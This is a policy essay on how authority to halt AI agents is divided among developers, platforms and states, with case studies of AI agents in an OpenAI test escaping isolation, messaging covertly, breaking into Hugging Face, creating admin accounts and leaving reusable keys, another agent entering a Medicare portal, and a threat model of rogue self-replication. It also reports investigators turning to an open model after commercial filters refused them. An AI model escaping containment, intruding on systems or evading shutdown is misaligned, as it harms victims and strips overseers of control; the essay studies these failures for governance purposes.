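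When a large developer makes an important change to its published safety plan, California now requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The developer does not need anyone's consent. Giving outsiders a veto over such changes would protect safety pledges better, but companies would then promise less, because they could not withdraw a promise on their own if it proved costly or mistaken.

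Having several veto players protects a limit only while at least one of them wants to keep it. Under the European Union's AI Act, most duties on high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027 unless the law was changed. In November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed postponing them. The European Parliament and a qualified majority of national governments (at least 55% of member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population) both had to agree.

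All the veto players agreed to the delay. The law, known as the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, so even supporters of the Act had reason to prefer a delay to duties that companies did not yet know how to meet. The Omnibus also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026, which may have made the delay easier for some legislators to accept. The case still shows the risk of relying on a large number of veto players, since a powerful industry can get its way by persuading them.

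### Making limits easier to change

The most direct remedy for deadlock is to let a majority decide. If the example required only three of the four players to agree, they could adopt any point up to 5 over the standards body's objection. In 1987 the European governments agreed to decide many questions by qualified majority, after years in which each had in practice held a veto. Tsebelis reports that hundreds of laws followed and that the single market was complete within five years. The voting rule was probably not the only cause, because the governments had also come to want a single market.

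The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer uses majority voting more narrowly. A two-thirds vote of its members, including a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing ones, can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers. Such an "adjustment" binds every member. In 1990 governments used one to set 2000 as the end date for most production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals in developed countries, and two years later they moved the date to 1996. Adding new chemicals, as governments did with hydrofluorocarbons, takes an amendment, which is slower and binds only the countries that ratify it.

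Members have so far reached every adjustment by consensus, but the possibility of being outvoted may have encouraged reluctant governments to compromise. An agreement on AI agents could copy this division. Members might vote to lower the purchase amount above which a person must confirm an order, while extending the agreement to a new kind of agent would again need everyone's consent.

The procedure for amending shipping rules is designed to overcome inertia more than opposition. Under the 1960 version of the main treaty on safety at sea, a change needed active acceptance from two-thirds of the members, and governments responded so slowly that none of the amendments came into force. The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance, under which a technical change takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the members or from members that together have at least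 half of the world's merchant tonnage.

In the example, the standards body is only a quarter of the membership, so its objection would not stop a new rule. But under the shipping treaty, a government that objects to a change is not bound by it. Under the same arrangement, the standards body would remain at 3, and operators who disliked the stricter rule could move to it. Tacit acceptance is therefore most useful for changes that hardly anyone opposes, such as a new format for reporting incidents.

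An expiry date changes what happens if talks fail. Suppose the rule at 3 will lapse on a fixed date, so that failure leaves no rule, which is 0 on the scale. The standards body would then accept anything up to 6, because 6 is no further from its ideal than 0 is. The other three would also accept 6, so the four could agree on a limit twice as strict as the present one. The danger is that a player that wants no rule can get that result by withholding agreement until the rule lapses.

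The effect of an expiry date therefore depends on which provision it applies to. In the June 2026 draft, both the new federal duties and the freeze on the broadest state powers would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). An expiry date on the freeze would automatically return the states' powers, while one on the duties would let any veto player end them by refusing to renew. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, thinks even a temporary freeze is too long: "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

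A legislature can create an emergency power by agreeing once, in advance, on the conditions for its use, so that one official can then act within hours. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A danger that builds up slowly might never count as imminent, and an official could misuse the power against a company that the government dislikes. Prompt court review and a short time limit on each suspension would reduce the risk of misuse.

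The current veto players would have to approve any of these remedies before it could weaken anyone's veto. Their approval should be easier to get before anyone knows whom a new power will be used against. In Rehm's fishing simulation, agents voted for an expulsion law far more often when the ballot didn't name the agent to be expelled. An emergency power over AI developers will probably be harder to pass once an emergency has begun and everyone knows which company would have to stop.

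## Stopping agents when authority is divided

An emergency power establishes who may order a company to stop its agents. Before anyone can use that power, somebody has to notice the harm and find out whose agents are causing it. Once the order is given, somebody has to carry it out and make sure it worked. Where authority is divided, these jobs often belong to different bodies.

### The steps of a halt

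Stopping the purchasing agent, once it starts placing orders that nobody authorised, takes six steps:

1. **Detect:** someone notices that the orders are wrong.
2. **Trace:** someone finds the agent's principal and the computer it runs on.
3. **Decide:** someone entitled to stop the agent chooses to do so.
4. **Send:** the order reaches whoever can carry it out.
5. **Enforce:** that person or firm cuts off the agent's model, computer or access.
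6. **Check:** someone confirms that the agent has stopped, along with any copies or helpers it started.

The table shows who can take each step under ordinary commercial arrangements and what changes if the company runs an open model on its own computer.

| Step | Developer's model on a rented computer | Open model on the company's own computer |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | The company, if it checks; a supplier may query an odd order | The same, but no developer or cloud provider sees any activity |
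| Trace | Marketplace, developer and cloud provider each have a customer account on file | Only the marketplace and the payment company have one |
| Decide | The company; each outside firm for its own service; a court | The company; the marketplace for its own site; a court |
| Send | The company uses its stop control; outsiders phone or write to a firm that can act | Outsiders have to reach the company itself |
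| Enforce | The company, the developer or the cloud provider | Whoever controls the computer; the marketplace can only refuse orders |
| Check | The company, helped by the cloud provider's records | The company alone |

When a company runs an agent's model on its own computer, its staff can still stop the agent by switching the computer off. But if the company refuses, cannot be found or has gone out of business, the developer and the cloud provider have nothing to switch off, and a state has to find the computer and seize it.

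A halt succeeds only if all six of its steps do. If each step independently succeeds 90% of the time, the halt succeeds 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the time. If a second, equally reliable body can also independently take each step, a step fails only when both bodies fail, and the halt's success rate rises to 0.99⁶, or 94%. Reaching that rate requires a backup at every step. If a hundred marketplaces watch for trouble but only one firm can enforce a halt, and it succeeds half the time, at most half of all halts will succeed.

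### What is missing on the open internet

On the open internet, no one is in a position to take several of these steps. Reid and colleagues found that the parts of a joint halt exist in separate institutions. Stock exchanges can suspend trading, software registries can withdraw a faulty package, and national computer-emergency teams help coordinate responses to attacks. But nobody has the authority to order a shutdown across platforms, so each operator decides for itself whether to shut down.

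Registries also have no shared way to undo a change. Suppose a corrupted tool appears in one public registry and two others copy it. The first registry's operators can restore yesterday's version within minutes, but agents that use the other two will keep loading the corrupted one. The operators of all three would have to agree on the last clean version and restore it. Reid and colleagues describe how a corrupted tool could affect agents at dozens of unconnected organisations within hours, so even a day of emails between operators could be too slow.

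An operator that acts alone takes a legal risk. Suppose a cloud provider hosts 1,000 agents that use the tool and knows that about ten of them have started to misbehave. It can't tell which ten, so it halts them all. If the halt costs the owners of the other 990 agents $200 per agent in missed business, they lose $198,000 in total and may sue. The halt mostly protects people who will never pay the provider anything. While the law on such interruptions is unclear, a cautious provider will wait for more evidence.

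The last gap is in detection. On the open internet, no single platform handles all the agents' interactions, so nobody can watch the whole population. Organisations could volunteer their records, or researchers could estimate the whole population from a sample, but these methods are at an early stage and no institution exists to run them.

A company can make up for some of this by setting limits that work before anyone detects a problem. Reid and colleagues suggest hard caps on how fast an agent acts, how much it spends in total and how often it uses each tool, along with a clearance period before deals become final. If the purchasing agent's orders took 24 hours to clear, halting the agent the same day would also cancel its orders. Caps are hard to set at the right level. A cap of 20 orders a day would contain a runaway agent, but it would also block a factory that was stocking up on valves.

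### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored.

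The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August, and they show how each step went.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Step |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and agents reaching the internet without permission | Detect |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop | Detect, then decide against a halt |
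| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal server offline and revokes the agents' credentials | Enforce |
| 7 July | The tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents did it | Detect |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, informs Hugging Face and blocks the test | Trace, decide, enforce |
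| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it | Enforce |
| 29 July | OpenAI reports shutting down one more version from the same family | Check |

Until the break-in, a single company, OpenAI, ran every step and owned the agents, the computers and the records. Control ought to be easiest in this setting. But OpenAI received an alert two weeks before the attack, and its staff let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs that the company missed or did not act on.

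The first pause shows why the last step matters. On 5 July OpenAI acted within hours of finding the damage, and it fixed the weaknesses it knew about. But the managers responsible for incidents had not grasped how much the agents were communicating, and the tests resumed before OpenAI had established that the behaviour had stopped. On 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents had found a new way to exchange messages and reach the internet.

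Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort serious signals from routine ones. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders spread through its internal systems over a weekend. The company removed them, rebuilt the affected machines and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

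Its investigators then tried to use other companies' commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that they could run on their own computers, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the days it would normally take. So a model that no developer could switch off helped the victim respond. An attacker could use the same model, which is why advocates of central control worry about open models.

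Tracing the attack required records from both OpenAI and Hugging Face. On 19 July agents set off an alert by interfering with OpenAI's own systems, and the investigation turned up credentials for Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also separately found the address of an OpenAI server. Neither company had identified the attacker on its own, although OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer worried about its data.

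It is less clear who ended the attack. Hugging Face expelled the intruders, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' activity peaked on 11 July and fell after many of their runs ended early the next day, for reasons the researchers could not establish. OpenAI's halt on 20 July came a week after the break-in, too late to interrupt the attack, though it prevented further harm.

No outsider has confirmed OpenAI's account of its own response. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt was on contract to it from Redwood Research, another research group. OpenAI set the scope of their work, excluding the company's investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat, and could redact anything not already public. They had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records and warn that these agents made mistakes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*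 reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether a developer's remedies would address the causes, work that could take weeks or months.

### The Medicare portal

An earlier incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got into files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later.

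Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on press reports and OpenAI's own statement, shows that the delay in telling the government had two parts. Nobody noticed the access for about eight weeks, until OpenAI found it in mid-August while reviewing old training and test records because of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI then took almost four weeks to tell the government. It said it had wanted to finish investigating first, and accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

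The warning was also passed on slowly after it arrived. OpenAI had emailed a public mailbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia, the agency responsible, read the email on 11 September, told Australia's signals intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach only on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

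The known harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said there was no sign of a wider breach of the agency's network. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's inquiry will also examine why its systems did not detect the intrusion.

The same developer told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection but took weeks to tell Australia. One likely reason is that Hugging Face had already announced an attack and was comparing records with OpenAI. Australia didn't know anything had happened, so it could not press for an answer. A victim in that position depends on the developer choosing to report the incident, or on a law that requires it to.

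### Agents that persist or copy themselves

Each incident involved agents that OpenAI had started. Stopping agents would be much harder if they could start others. In rogue replication, an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and avoids shutdown, so that its copies keep running after the task is over and without any principal's permission. Reid and colleagues note that the copies' actions would still be traceable to the organisation that deployed the first agent, even if that organisation believed it had switched everything off.

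The sixth step then becomes the hardest. Suppose an agent has made 1,000 copies and a halt reaches 990 of them. If the remaining ten double in number every week, there will be more than 1,000 again after seven weeks. Stopping 99% of the agents therefore only delays the problem, unless somebody finds the rest or cuts off the money and computers they need to multiply.

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. As summarised in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, it concluded that agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not make them highly robust against people actively trying to shut them down. More capable models have appeared since. The conclusion also assumes that somebody is trying to shut the deployment down, but in the Medicare case nobody knew there was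 anything to shut down.

The July attack involved simpler forms of persistence. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down all work with the model family, but it then found a version still in use, which it stopped on 29 July. That version was easy to miss because it had little traffic. Agents can also leave behind access that remains after they are stopped. On 19 July agents running on a different model found access keys that earlier agents had left on a shared server, and used them to regain administrator powers. Switching off every agent on 13 July would have left those keys in place for the next test. Responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

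A company can limit the danger by capping how many copies of itself an agent may start and how much those copies may spend in total. These caps work only on systems the company controls. Reid and colleagues also suggest building agents on models too weak to replicate, but they consider working out how capable a model must be to replicate more a job for leading AI developers and safety researchers than for the companies that use agents.

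### What each side can claim from the incidents

Supporters of central control can point to the speed of OpenAI's halts. Once it knew that its agents were involved, it blocked the test the same day and withdrew the model within five days. It didn't have to persuade a standards body, wait for a vote or ask a court. No group of independent authorities could easily have matched that speed, because only OpenAI controlled the computers. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems but couldn't stop them from attacking someone else.

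However, OpenAI had the same power on 27 June, when its staff let the test continue. Central control let OpenAI carry out a decision quickly, but it did not ensure that the decision was good. Staff running a test have reasons to want it finished, and nobody outside the company knew enough to overrule them.

The case for many centres rests on outsiders who detected or refused harmful actions by agents without needing permission from a central body. Hugging Face detected an attack that OpenAI had not recognised as its own, but reacted after the agents were already inside. The open-source maintainer in the UK AI Security Institute's test turned down an agent's malicious code in time to prevent the harm.

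These successes probably make outsiders look more reliable than they are, because attacks that every outsider missed are less likely to become known. No outsider noticed the Medicare breach, and it became known only because OpenAI went back through its records.

The lowest layer, the group of agents itself, did little to restrain its members. The agents developed conventions such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, but used them to coordinate their work. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* quotes the case of an agent that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Around 700 other agents took part.

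### What central control could not have reached

Even if a national authority could have ordered any AI developer to stop, it would not have known which one to order when Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. Hugging Face could not say whether the agents ran on a commercial model or an open one. By the time Hugging Face and OpenAI had traced the attack, OpenAI was already stopping its tests.

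On 16 July, the authority could have skipped the tracing and ordered every developer to suspend tests of this kind. That would probably have prevented the interference with OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, but it would also have interrupted other developers who had done nothing wrong. The order would not have helped if the attacker had been using an open model at home.

If the developer had been foreign, an American official's order to stop would also have had no legal force in its country. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. The two companies solved the case by sharing records voluntarily, but investigators might have had to go through diplomats to get the same records from abroad.

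Central authority could have made the most difference earlier. If OpenAI had been required to report the 27 June alert to someone with the power to halt the test, a second decision-maker would have had two weeks to act before the break-in. The duty to report would have mattered as much as the power to halt, since a regulator can't act on an alert it doesn't know about.

### What more layers would not have fixed

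Extra safeguards inside OpenAI would have added little if they relied on the same equipment. Many of its tests used one shared set of credentials for the same internal server, which the agents used both to communicate with one another and to escape. A fault there was therefore a common-cause failure, meaning that it could affect many tests at once. OpenAI now says its controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another.

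More outside bodies would not have changed the decision of 27 June either, unless OpenAI had told them about the alert. In Australia, the warning already had to pass from a mailbox to an agency, then to the signals directorate, a minister and the prime minister's office, and twelve days went by before anyone contacted OpenAI. A phone line staffed at night would have helped more than another office, which would have added one more point where the email could be delayed.

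## Central floors under layered rule-making

A legal duty on OpenAI to report intrusions within a day would probably have sped up the warning to Australia, while another office would not have. Such a duty is a floor, a minimum rule that lower layers may tighten but not relax. In a middle position between central control and polycentric authority, a central authority sets and enforces a few floors and leaves everything else to the layers.

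### The rule for combining layers

The arrangement needs three provisions:

1. Any layer may set a stricter limit than the floor, or stop an agent, wherever it has authority.
2. No layer may permit what the floor forbids.
3. Every halt names the authority that ordered it, and only that authority may lift it, unless a court overturns the order.

If *F* is the strictness of the floor and *L*₁ to *L*ₙ are the limits of the layers with authority over an act, the agent has to meet

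max(*F*, *L*₁, …, *L*ₙ).

Suppose the floor is 4 on the earlier scale from 0 to 10. An agent whose platform requires 3 and whose developer requires 5 has to meet 5. If it moves to a platform and a model that both require 2, it still has to meet 4.

A floor also helps rule-makers that want to set stricter rules. In the switching model, a strict body facing a rival that demanded nothing could impose rules costing at most 10, the cost of switching. If a floor makes every operator spend 8, the strict body can impose rules costing up to 18 before its clients leave.

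The rule works only if people can tell which of two limits is stricter, and sometimes they can't. A marketplace that keeps every agent's messages for five years is stricter about evidence and laxer about privacy than one that deletes them after a month. The rule also treats stopping as the safe choice, but halting an agent that orders oxygen for a hospital could kill someone. A floor for such agents would have to require that a person be able to take over.

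### Whether Ostrom wanted a floor

Although Elinor Ostrom is known as a defender of local control, *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1999) makes larger governments responsible for protecting all citizens' rights and overseeing how smaller bodies use their authority. She also expected large and small bodies each to help when the other failed.

One of her examples, the Maine lobster fishery of the 1990s, contains a floor. Harbor gangs decided who could set traps and where. State law set minimum and maximum sizes for lobsters and protected females that carried eggs or that fishers had notched to mark as breeders. A gang could add its own rules, but it could not let its members keep a protected female. The state left the number of fishers to the gangs, and neither tried to limit the total catch.

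The state also threatened to close the fishery in the late 1920s, when lobsters were scarce and many communities were ignoring the rules. By the late 1930s most fishers were complying and the stock had recovered, although Ostrom cautions that nobody can show that one caused the other. In the 1990s about six patrol officers on the water were enough for 6,800 lobster fishers, because the gangs did most of the enforcement.

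In Washington State, a court decision in the 1970s gave Indian tribes with treaty rights half of the salmon passing through their usual fishing areas. The state then had to manage the salmon jointly with 21 tribes. According to Ostrom, the state's involvement made it safe for each group to accept strict conservation, because each knew the others were doing the same. A marketplace that wants to check agents more carefully, but fears losing customers to a careless rival, needs the same assurance.

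These examples do not make her a supporter of central safety control. She wanted governments to recognise local rules, which limits the centre as well as the layers, and described a system in which no single authority dominates the others. The gangs also punished intruders by secretly destroying their traps, which was illegal, so the local order depended partly on the state not enforcing one of its own minimum rules.

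### Browser makers and certificate issuers

Many issuers compete to provide website certificates, but Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla can each remove any issuer from their browser's trusted list. Issuers must also meet minimum requirements that they and the browser makers agree on in an industry forum. Issuers may add further checks, such as whether a company legally exists.

In March 2017 Google's Chrome team accused Symantec, one of the largest certificate issuers, of failing to ensure proper checks on at least 30,000 certificates over several years. Symantec called this exaggerated and put the number at 127. Google settled its plan for phasing out Symantec's certificates that July. Chrome stopped accepting the older ones in April 2018 and the rest from Symantec's old systems in October 2018, almost 15 months after the plan was final. By then Symantec had sold the business to another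 issuer, DigiCert. Mozilla postponed the last step of its own phase-out until December because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used the old certificates.

Entrust had less time. On 27 June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates, citing years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. It later set the cutoff at 11 November, four and a half months after the announcement. Existing certificates worked until they expired, so Entrust's customers could replace them at the normal time. Apple and Mozilla later set their own dates.

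Browser makers can also act much faster. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and created false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers began withdrawing trust within days of the discovery, and DigiNotar was bankrupt within a month.

No single company has central safety control here, since each browser maker decides only for its own users. But website owners want their sites to work in every major browser, so an issuer has to satisfy every major browser maker, and the strictest one effectively sets the floor. Several centres can therefore maintain a floor together if users cannot easily do without any of them. Agents have no such gatekeepers yet. The nearest equivalents are the few developers whose models most agents use, but operators can often switch between them.

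The Symantec case also shows how size protects an offender. Suddenly withdrawing trust in its certificates would have broken many honest websites, so for more than a year people kept relying on an issuer whose checks Google considered inadequate. A model developer whose agents handle much of a country's purchasing would have the same protection, unless its customers had a substitute ready.

### Trading halts on every exchange

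More than a dozen American stock exchanges compete for the same trades. They set their own fees and can stop their own trading. On 8 July 2015 a software fault stopped trading on the New York Stock Exchange for more than three and a half hours, while other exchanges kept trading the stocks listed there.

For market-wide halts, by contrast, all the exchanges have the same rule, approved by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It applies when the S&P 500 index of large companies falls sharply from the previous day's close.

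| Fall in the index | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt everywhere | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt everywhere | Trading continues |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

No exchange can stay open to attract the others' business, and nobody has to negotiate a halt while prices are falling. The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, and trading resumed after 15 minutes each time. These halts give traders time to think and find buyers, but prices can still fall further afterwards, as they did on 16 March 2020, when the index closed about 12% down.

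The rule depends on a public number that nobody disputes, and no comparable index exists for harm by AI agents. A regulator could choose a substitute, such as the number of registries in which a corrupted tool has appeared, but someone would first have to collect the figures, and operators might argue about what counts as corrupted. For most dangers from agents, a person would still have to decide whether to order a halt.

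### Dividing functions between the centre and the layers

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues offer a general scheme, taken from James Madison, for deciding what belongs at the centre. Madison helped design the American constitution, which divides power between the federal government and the states. In this scheme, the centre is mainly responsible for "stability", meaning that the system holds together and no one actor dominates it. Distributed bodies are responsible for "aspiration", meaning room for people and communities to experiment and pursue their own aims.

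| Centre | Distributed bodies |
|---|---|
| A duty on those who deploy AI to act in the interest of the people it affects | Assessments that let a community refuse an AI system |
| Oversight bodies that can demand evidence | Open-source, public and private AI development side by side |
| Areas closed to AI decisions, such as criminal sentencing and asylum | A human override in high-stakes fields |
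| Publicly owned AI infrastructure | Expiry dates on an AI system's authority to decide |

The ban on AI in criminal sentencing is a clear floor. A local refusal also fits the rule, because it makes the limit stricter. The human override is harder to place because Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list it with the distributed bodies but call it mandatory. Some higher authority would presumably have to impose it.

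They warn that too much distribution can lead rule-makers to undercut one another and that too much centralisation creates single points of failure. They think a central body should be small but have strong powers, with the other layers free to act quickly. They would move functions to the centre temporarily when AI capabilities advance fast enough to create risks for the whole system, and hand them back when rules become too rigid.

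Their scheme is conceptual and untested in practice. It also leaves out the hardest part of the rule for agents, which is emergency halts. They mention kill switches as something a state can use against AI, but they do not include a halt in their list of central functions or say who could lift one.

### The purchasing agent under a floor

Suppose both states in the purchasing example adopt a floor that requires a person to confirm any order above $10,000. Suppose they also name one safety office that can halt an agent in both countries.

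| Company requires confirmation above | Marketplace requires it above | Limit the agent must meet |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $5,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |

In the last case, the agent could still place repeated unauthorised orders of $8,000 each. A lower floor would catch these but would also delay all other buyers' routine orders. The company's own limits and checks therefore remain the main protection against this kind of mistake.

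The floor adds more when the victims are outsiders. In the earlier example, an agent bought the ingredients of a dangerous chemical from five marketplaces, each of which saw one harmless purchase. If the marketplaces have to report such purchases to the safety office, the office can see the combination and order a halt. None of the five may then readmit the agent, and its developer and cloud provider have to cut it off.

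An ordinary suspension by one marketplace would not bind the others, because it concerns that marketplace's own risk.

If the neighbouring state did not adopt the floor, its marketplaces could keep accepting the agent after a halt. The first state could still act against the company and any developer or cloud provider within its reach. If the company ran an open model on its own computer, the safety office would have to act against the company itself, and registration would help the office find it.

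### A floor that is wrong for everyone

A mistake by a central authority affects everyone at once, as in Ostrom's example of the coast. One such mistake was a rule introduced in China's stock market in January 2016, which halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The two thresholds were so close that traders who feared being locked in had reason to sell as soon as prices approached the first. Trading ended early on 4 January and again on 7 January, the second time within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

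A floor that is too lax does less damage than one that is too strict, because the layers can add stricter rules of their own. If the $10,000 limit turns out to be too lax, a marketplace can require confirmation above $2,000 without anyone's permission. But if the floor requires confirmation above $100, no layer can relax it, and staff may approve hundreds of requests a day without reading them.

Defenders of central floors can therefore reply that the centre should set them only where an overly strict rule would do little damage compared with the harm it is meant to prevent. A ban on releasing malicious software meets this test because few honest businesses need to release any. A limit on the size of ordinary purchases probably does not, so the states in the example would do better to leave the $10,000 rule to companies and marketplaces and keep the power to halt.

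The centre also needs a quick way to correct itself. China's regulator could act within hours because it did not need anyone else's consent. But an authority with that freedom can also loosen a floor under pressure from industry, so it should have to publish its reasons and face a prompt review.

### A centre that expands its remit

An authority created to handle a few dangers may gradually take on more, as happened with browser makers. In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a website certificate from 825 days to 398. The browser makers supported the change, but the issuers voted it down. Apple then announced that its own browser would enforce the shorter limit from September 2020, and the other large browser makers followed. The change may well have been right, since a shorter life limits the damage from a stolen certificate. But the browser makers had gone from removing unreliable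 issuers to also overriding the issuers' vote on a general rule.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn that powers a state acquires in an emergency can become permanent, especially when AI makes surveillance cheaper. They suggest automatic expiry for emergency AI systems, public reports on their use, and independent boards that can revoke permission to use them.

Under this approach, the law would give the safety office a short list of subjects, and each new subject would need a new vote. A halt would expire after a few days unless a court extended it. American securities law has similar restraints. The SEC can suspend all stock trading for up to 90 days, but only after the president confirms that he does not disapprove.

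These restraints make expansion slower and more visible, but they cannot prevent it, since a legislature that wants a powerful office can vote for one. They would also delay the response to a danger outside the list, because the legislature would have to vote first.

### Platforms that block rival agents

Letting any layer stop an agent also gives companies a respectable-sounding reason to exclude competitors. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) explains why large platforms would want to do this. A shopping agent that works for the user can compare prices across sites and ignore advertisements, while a platform's own agent can favour the platform's products and learn so much about its user that switching becomes hard.

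In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that platforms already have almost unlimited discretion to block agents, often without telling the user. They propose that a person entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent instead. The agent would identify itself and show that someone had authorised it. The platform would disclose which agents it blocks and why.

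A restriction would then have to serve its stated purpose, be the mildest measure that does so, and have harms that don't outweigh its benefits. Acceptable purposes include preventing fraud, protecting other people's privacy and keeping servers from overloading, but not protecting the platform from competition. Pattison and colleagues also doubt that lost advertising revenue is a good reason, since people may already use ad blockers.

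Agents do burden platforms, however. Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person making the same request. That figure is anecdotal, and Pattison and colleagues add that programs collecting training data, which their proposal would not protect, still cause most of the automated load. Their claim that an agent gains nothing for itself by using a site is less convincing, because the agent's supplier may gain subscription fees and a stronger position against the site.

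Suppose the marketplace suspends the purchasing agent after 40 orders in an hour. The suspension can help prevent fraud, but asking a person at the company to confirm the orders might be enough. If the marketplace's own buying agent can place 40 orders in an hour without being suspended, preventing fraud is probably not the real reason for the suspension.

A platform should not have to prove all this before it acts, because an attack could be over by then. It could be allowed to stop an agent immediately for, say, two days, provided it gives its reason and applies the same rule to its own agents. To keep the agent out for longer, it would have to show evidence to an independent body. Pattison and colleagues would accept safety test results as evidence, so the platform would not have to wait for someone to be harmed.

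This would give users a floor too, a minimum right of access that platforms could not reduce. It could conflict with the safety floor when a user wants access for an agent that the safety office has halted. The halt would have to prevail until the office or a court lifted it, because otherwise an operator could evade it by claiming to act for a customer.
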